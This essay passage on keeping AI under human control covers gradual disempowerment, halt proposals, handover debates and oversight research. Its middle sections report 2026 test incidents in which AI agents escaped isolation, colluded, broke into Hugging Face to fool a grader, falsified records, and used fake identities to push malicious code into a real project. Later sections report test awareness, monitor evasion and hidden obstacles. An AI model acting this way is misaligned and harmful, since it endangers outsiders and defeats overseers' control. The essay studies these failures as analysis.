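"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could also lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. It argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. People influence these institutions directly by voting and shopping, and indirectly through the threat to stop cooperating.

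Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon cripple it, so it has to keep workers reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and 80% of the revenue comes from a few AI companies, a strike threatens at most 20% of it, and the government has less to fear from its citizens and more to fear from the companies. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states funded by oil, whose rulers can govern without taxpayers' consent because they hardly tax anyone. AI could also make rulers less dependent on soldiers. Some dictators have fallen because their troops refused to fire on a crowd, and an army of machines might not refuse.

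Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could lobby for laws that made further replacement easier, and AI-generated media could make the change seem normal. Each step would make sense to whoever took it. For example, a company that kept its human managers out of principle would lose business to one that replaced them. Nobody would decide to take power away from people, so there would be no obvious moment to stop.

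One objection is that institutions also respond to people they do not need. Pensioners rarely work and never serve in the army, but democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. Rights and elections can outlast the conditions that produced them. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who share their interest in elections, and someone has to enforce a court's ruling when a government ignores it. The example shows that a minority can keep its influence without being needed, but not whether a whole population could.

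Another objection is that aligned AI would solve the problem. It would help, but it would not remove the competition. If everybody had an AI system that faithfully served them, it could warn them that they were losing influence and represent them in politics. But a factory owner's assistant would still advise replacing the workers, since the owner's rivals were about to do the same. People without property would also have weaker assistants, or none.

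Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that AI will displace humanity. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who expected this would have predicted, five or ten years ago, far more unemployment from systems as capable as today's. This is good evidence that displacement is slower than they expected, but weaker evidence about how far it will eventually go. Ball admits that he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people, he thinks society may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles.

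The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), fears that within five to twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters who do not understand the financial system cannot instruct officials to change it, even if every official is willing to obey.

Off switches and safety tests would do little about this, because every system could pass its tests while people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy and the state, taxing the revenue that AI generates, keeping people in charge of key decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own or do by themselves. They would also strengthen democratic institutions so that these can keep up with AI. A halt would allow more time for such reforms, but people would still have to carry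 them out.

### The AI Futures Project's reply to "normal technology"

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has also written the most detailed answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say AI cannot do. It then disputes six of their claims.

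The first is that adoption will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that courts and hospitals still rely mostly on decades-old statistical methods to predict reoffending or illness. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already countered figures of this kind by noting that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor measure, since an official could get a tariff rate from a chatbot in one sitting.

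The dispute about doctors matters less than it seems, because the group's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The group has been largely right about the companies. Clark said in October 2025 that AI was improving "bits of the next AI". Less than a year later, Anthropic said Claude was writing over 90% of its codebase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

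Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could not safely let them practise at full scale. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the limit is how much the software learns from each hour on the road, which can improve. It agrees that progress will be continuous, but continuous progress can still be very fast, just as a mountain slope can be continuous and still be dangerous to ski down. This is a good objection to the continuity hypothesis, which depends on warnings arriving early enough for people to act on them.

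The group mocks the objection that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. By the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a person, because it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. Yet a jumbo jet is larger. The comparison refutes the claim that the word "superintelligence" has no meaning, but not the claim that ability at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, has a ceiling close to the best human performance.

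The fourth claim, that people can control AI without aligning it, is the most important for human control. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of any safety plan while AI is close to human level. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

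The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary computer security methods would hold against much stronger AI. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everybody else. He says a good password is enough against everybody else, but nothing is enough against Mossad. Ordinary security assumes that you know which programs are on your side, that attackers will spend only so much on you, and that they cannot overturn the legal system that protects you. An intelligence agency cannot make these assumptions, so it checks that its staff are loyal as well as securing its computers. Alignment is the AI equivalent of that loyalty, and the AI Futures Project would rather build systems that do not want to harm people than try to withstand ones that do.

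Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power, can reply that Mossad has a budget, agents and a state behind it, and that an AI system gets such things only if people provide them. That is a fair point about a program in a sandbox, but it is weaker for a system that a company runs in thousands of copies, with access to its own code and research computers.

Another problem with the analogy is that intelligence agencies do not rely on loyalty alone. They also limit employees to the secrets their jobs require, because they know that some traitors pass the checks. AI companies are worse at checking loyalty than spy agencies, since the UK's AI Security Institute knows of no method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as intended. So the argument is a good one against relying on control alone, which means betting that AI will stay weak enough to contain, but it is no reason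 to relax control before anyone can tell whether a model is aligned.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection to resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have better AI than attackers. The group says that if both sides' systems are misaligned, there is no defence, and the systems might make a deal with each other that harms the people who deployed them.

The last two disputes are about how to act under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero, and contrast it with the risk of nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly firmer. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The AI Futures Project adds that in early March 2020 many people thought a global pandemic was too speculative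 to worry about. It also rejects waiting because the danger may be decades away, and gives antibiotic resistance as an example of a problem that earlier generations could have prevented cheaply. Being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to treat it as safe. But this doesn't settle how much freedom or economic growth people should give up to reduce the risk, and the two sides disagree about that.

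The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" because both sides want transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reports and international cooperation. It would also accept limits on what companies may develop, and treaties that slow down both the United States and China.

### What a halt would involve

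To verify a halt, inspectors need something they can count, and supporters of a halt have mostly chosen computer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would put all large collections of advanced AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest making it illegal to own more than a set number of chips without monitoring, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient AI, because better methods let people do more with fewer chips. They think governments must be ready to uphold the treaty by force, even by destroying a data centre in a country that refuses to comply.

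*Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that people will either lose control to AI or hand it over if companies continue on their present course. Aguirre would cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run a system. He would also impose strict liability on developers of systems that are all three of highly autonomous, general and capable. Companies could still build powerful tools that lack one of these properties.

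Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to nonproliferation, that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, applies here too. Supporters of a halt think advanced chips are such a bottleneck, since very few companies can make them and the largest data centres are hard to hide. They are probably right about the next frontier model, but chips would become less of a bottleneck as methods improved, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as hardware. Those restrictions would be far more intrusive than the export controls on encryption that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a failure. A halt would also delay any medicines that the models never built would have helped to find.

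How long a halt should last depends on the argument for it. The 2026 declaration for AI tools sets conditions for lifting its ban on superintelligence, so it implies that superintelligence may one day be safe to build. If Yampolskiy is right, it will never be safe and the ban should be permanent.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits, and safeguards would be required before each step up. Such a limit needs a measure of how far AI is ahead of people, and a single number would be misleading for systems that surpass the best mathematicians but fail at much easier tasks.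 An agreement among rivals also faces the prisoner's dilemma that weakens voluntary promises to slow down.

### Handing decisions to AI on purpose

Five days earlier, Axios had reported that many people at Anthropic hold a very different view. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees there now agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep it.

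Supporters of handing control to AI use the example of cars. If human drivers killed 40,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 8,000, insisting on human drivers would cause 32,000 more deaths a year, which would be hard to justify. Supporters extend the argument to any field in which AI demonstrably does better than people, such as curing diseases or preventing disasters. They consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control in those fields.

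Others expect a handover without wanting one. Ball calls this expectation the "silent consensus" of the AI industry, and says that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He told a Harvard audience that he despises this consensus, and has published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an unnamed builder of AI at a large company says that he sees no alternative to rule by an AI system, which he hopes will be benevolent. He would prefer another outcome, but he fears extinction more. Rule by a benevolent AI is the natural choice if the only alternative is extinction, but halting AI development or limiting AI capability would be a third option.

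Mills linked the view to Dario Amodei, citing several years of his remarks. In February 2026 Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He has said that AI systems may one day lead scientific research and give orders to human researchers. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mills also mentioned a slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though the slide is several years old and is weak evidence of what anyone at the company thinks now.

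Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he distinguished letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he says that more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and will save many lives, but that some deployments may have to slow down or stop to protect jobs. He would also limit how autonomously AI may build more powerful AI. According to Castro, he compared rule by AI with autocracy and argued that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

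The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stands by its report. Most of those remarks fit his distinction, because braking a car and running a laboratory are tasks. His remark about an economy in which AI decides what to reward fits it badly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he presented that economy only as one possibility and said the system's judgements could derive from human values.

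There is a good reason for Amodei's distinction. Almost everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so a safety record can show that an AI driver should replace a human one. In politics, people disagree about the goal. Two voters may agree on all the facts about a tax and still want different rates, because one cares more about equality and the other about growth. No track record could show that an AI system had chosen the right rate. Voters can also remove a government they dislike, but they might not be able to remove an AI system once they had given it the power to govern.

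But AI could come to govern people one task at a time. A hospital might let AI decide which patients to admit first, a bank might let it decide who gets a loan, and a ministry might let it draft the rules for both. AI would then be making many of the decisions that governments and public services now make, though nobody would have voted to be governed by it. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of drift. A rule against AI government would not prevent it unless somebody kept track of how many tasks had been handed over.

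Supporters of a handover also need AI to be aligned more than anyone else does. Their evidence would come from years when people could still correct the system, and they would have to infer that it would behave as well once nobody could. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that inference to fail. A city can limit the danger from unsafe self-driving cars by taking them off the road, but a society that had handed over its government might have no similar way to remove an unsafe system.

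Amodei's rivals quickly defended human control. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about AI government, and Alexandr Wang of Meta said that people should not accept one. Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans. The complaint has some merit, because all these companies sell agents that do more and more work by themselves, but it applies to Anthropic's products as well. The companies also have commercial reasons to talk about human control. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of a handover feeds the public backlash against AI, and Anthropic had gone public only a week before Amodei's post.

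Someone who accepts the argument from cars could still insist on being able to reverse each handover. A city might let AI dispatch its ambulances but keep enough trained dispatchers to take the work back within an hour. It would have to pay those dispatchers to do very little, and if the AI performed well, the city council would find the expense harder to defend each year.

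## Do today's AI systems behave like controllable tools?

A city that lets AI dispatch its ambulances relies on the system to stay within its limits until somebody takes the work back. The most detailed evidence on whether today's systems stay within their limits comes from two incidents in July 2026. Investigators read the agents' records, including the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and published what they found. Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks.

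### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second week of July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can attack software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw did not lead to the flag.

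*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but gave them free use of its models.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a system they used to install software, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, after one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. They got into the company's internal systems, copied private data and shared it through the same system they used for messages. They also took over a cloud computer that another organisation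 was renting.

They seem to have done all this to pass the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They expected an automated grader to read their records and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to fool the grader. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grading worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

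Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in the hours before the attack took part in it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". The LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one case in which an agent called another agent's activity malicious and stayed out of it.

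Some agents also falsified their own records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small trials of the technique, and wherever the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the grader rather than people. But a successfully falsified transcript may look normal, so the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

OpenAI had received a warning when an agent gained administrator access to the same software system on 26 June and the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given the agents this access, wiped the messages they had left and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving each other messages again. Most of the attack ended early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues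 do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI says agents later compromised parts of its own systems, but the investigators had agreed with the company not to cover that period or the extent of the security damage.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view. So their account may be too favorable to the agents.

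### The attack on a software project

Later in July, agents in a British government test targeted individual people. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise involving seven models. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

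In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

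AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise could not be solved within its scope. That mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes went outside the scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI concludes that they did so to complete the task.

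The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone's vigilance. It has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

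### Poor security, misalignment or both?

Each explanation of the incidents has different implications, which researchers can partly test.

| Reading | What went wrong | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor security | The testers left routes open to real targets. | Different models behave much alike in the same set-up, and a model stops when it learns that its target is real. |
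| Misalignment | The models put finishing the task ahead of limits they could have recognised. | Models behave differently in the same set-up, and learning the facts does not stop the worst of them. |
| Both | Misaligned models met weak barriers. | Either stronger barriers or a better-aligned model would have prevented most of the trouble. |

Yann LeCun and the programmer Simon Willison blame poor security. Willison found the attacks in the AISI test "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. Plenty of evidence supports this view. OpenAI restarted its tests three days after the outage without blocking the agents' means of communication. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Wijk and colleagues think the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face.

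But poor security cannot explain why only some models attack. The AISI study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which attacking an outsider was possible but out of scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.5 never did in the same scenarios.

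Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident to find out whether Mythos 5 had been mistaken about its target. In the original run, it had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, using a summary of its earlier work made by compaction, the process that Summer Yue suspected had lost her instructions to OpenClaw. A simulator without internet access produced all the responses, so nobody was at risk. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

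With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm, though they did so less often than Mythos 5.

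The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument in Mythos 5's answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Ordinary errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The model argued, for example, that the maintainer must be fake because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers use such assistants. It sometimes even took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They did not have access to Anthropic's training data, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, this is a version of the problem Jack Clark described with the boat that kept hitting the same barrel.

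One result partly supports the people who blame the set-up. When the researchers added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 replays. This plain prohibition worked far better than the facts that should have been enough to stop the model, and AISI had not given one in July. The same order in the user's own instructions might have worked better still. But the agents at OpenAI did have an explicit rule about how to get the flag, and they put enormous effort into getting round it. The "DO NOT ATTACK" order is also a poor substitute for a barrier, because it still failed in three of the 25 replays.

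The evidence fits the third reading best. Weak security explains how the agents reached real targets, and misalignment explains why they attacked them. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) likewise said that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly, and that alignment failures had contributed to the incident. The agents that attacked in both incidents were therefore not behaving as tools, but in 112 of AISI's 122 runs the agents made no such attack.

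### Are newer models better behaved?

There is good evidence that companies can reduce this behaviour. In the 100 simulated exercises, the rate was 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but among its later models it was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. An earlier test measured a different fault, destructive actions on a working computer system. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's figures, reports that the failure rate fell from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

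But Mythos 5, which came out soon after Mythos Preview, was the model that attacked the open-source project. A low score on one kind of misconduct evidently did not carry over to the next model in a different situation. OpenAI's models also got worse in AISI's exercises, from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for not attacking. The later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is a much better reason to stop.

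In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its newest models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduce these omissions. Hiding a missing file does less damage than attacking a stranger, but it prevents human supervisors from correcting the problem.

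A model may also behave well because it has noticed the test. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the later models' improvement comes from better alignment rather than from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains it. According to OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was in a test, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

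Researchers could disguise tests more thoroughly, or replay real work in which nothing suggests a test. If the newer models still behaved well, their good record would be much stronger evidence of control.

People noticed both incidents within days, which is also reassuring, and neither led to a disaster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

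That is a very wide search, though in most of those transcripts the model probably never had the chance to attack anyone. Incidents can also easily stay hidden. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The two July incidents came to light partly because the agents acted conspicuously. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

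### Safe because they are not yet capable enough

Anthropic has argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

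The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

Limited capability protects people from AI in the way a high shelf keeps scissors from a small child. The shelf works whether or not the child has learned to leave scissors alone, but it stops working when the child grows. That protection is real, and someone deciding whether to use one of the July models had good reason to be reassured by METR's conclusion. But limited capability isn't control, because it depends on what the models cannot yet do, and companies are working hard to make them more capable.

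Better alignment might make up for the loss, but only if it improves fast enough. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, and that it was also more able than earlier models to work around restrictions. If a new model attempts something harmful one fifth as often as the old one but succeeds ten times as often when it tries, it does twice as much harm despite being better aligned.

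This margin appears to be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they get bigger, in which case a review of one model would be a poor guide to the next.

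Outsiders cannot freely examine the companies' most capable models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

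This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't include how often the models misbehaved or how strong the barriers were. Employees may also disagree about what counts as hard to control. Still, the evidence is what we would expect if METR is right that limited capability has been the main thing keeping models under control. Anthropic's remark about internal models is also well founded, since the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

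### What tests can say about ordinary use

The July incidents do not show how likely most people's AI assistants are to misbehave, because most people use AI with filters switched on, for tasks that have a solution, and have no reason to ask it to hack anything. The rate of nine bad runs out of 43 applies to one model in one difficult exercise. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing and that its test conditions do not reflect how the public gets these models. Some customers' use is closer to the test conditions because, as iTnews points out, Anthropic gives invited organisations Mythos 5 for defensive security work without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

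Staged tests, by contrast, can cover everyday situations, but the model may realise that they are staged, which can distort the results in either direction. In 89% of its runs of AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked only because it treated the victims as imaginary. A model that suspects that its alignment is being tested may instead behave better than it would in real use.

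The attacks should still be taken seriously, because Mythos 5 also said that its target was simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. That is a small share, but a model that mistakes its work for a simulation may do real damage while reasoning that the damage isn't real.

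A perfect test score does not rule out rare failures. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs, but by a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of runs), the true rate in such exercises could still be as high as about 1%. It could perhaps be higher, because the runs used only 100 different scenarios. A company that gave the model 100,000 similar tasks could not rule out 1,000 attacks. The rate for ordinary office work is probably far lower, but nobody can calculate it from a hacking exercise.

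Short tests may also miss behaviour that appears over longer periods. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that companies should release models in stages and keep monitoring them in use.

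## Do human overseers catch AI mistakes?

Monitoring an AI system in use helps only if somebody notices when it goes wrong. The European Union has made this job a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, tells developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Overseers must be able to:

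- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

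Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't say what share of errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight is still hard to define, as is sufficient awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on developers and does too little about the design and context that cause the bias. A bank could therefore comply fully with Article 14 while its overseers miss most of the mistakes.

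### What earlier research found

Lawmakers were requiring human oversight long before the AI Act, mostly without checking whether people can provide it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. This does little, because an official who approves every output without reading it may satisfy the rule. Fourteen emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely.

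Discretion helps only if people override the advice in the right cases, and Green found that they usually don't. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges made the opposite mistake by often overriding an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

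Green also complains that a human overseer makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. An agency can buy the software because a person has the last word, and then blame that person when the software fails.

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 of these experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

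The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in their review shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
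| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have no good way of knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong. If this is right, oversight will get harder in every field where AI overtakes the people who check it.

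These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the review in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

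The two reviews contradict the common assumption that adding a person to a good system can only make it safer. But they don't show that oversight is useless. The experiments measured average performance, whereas an overseer may be there to prevent one very bad outcome, and an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software is better at a task.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

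The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, which is one of the purposes Article 14 gives it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sums task or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

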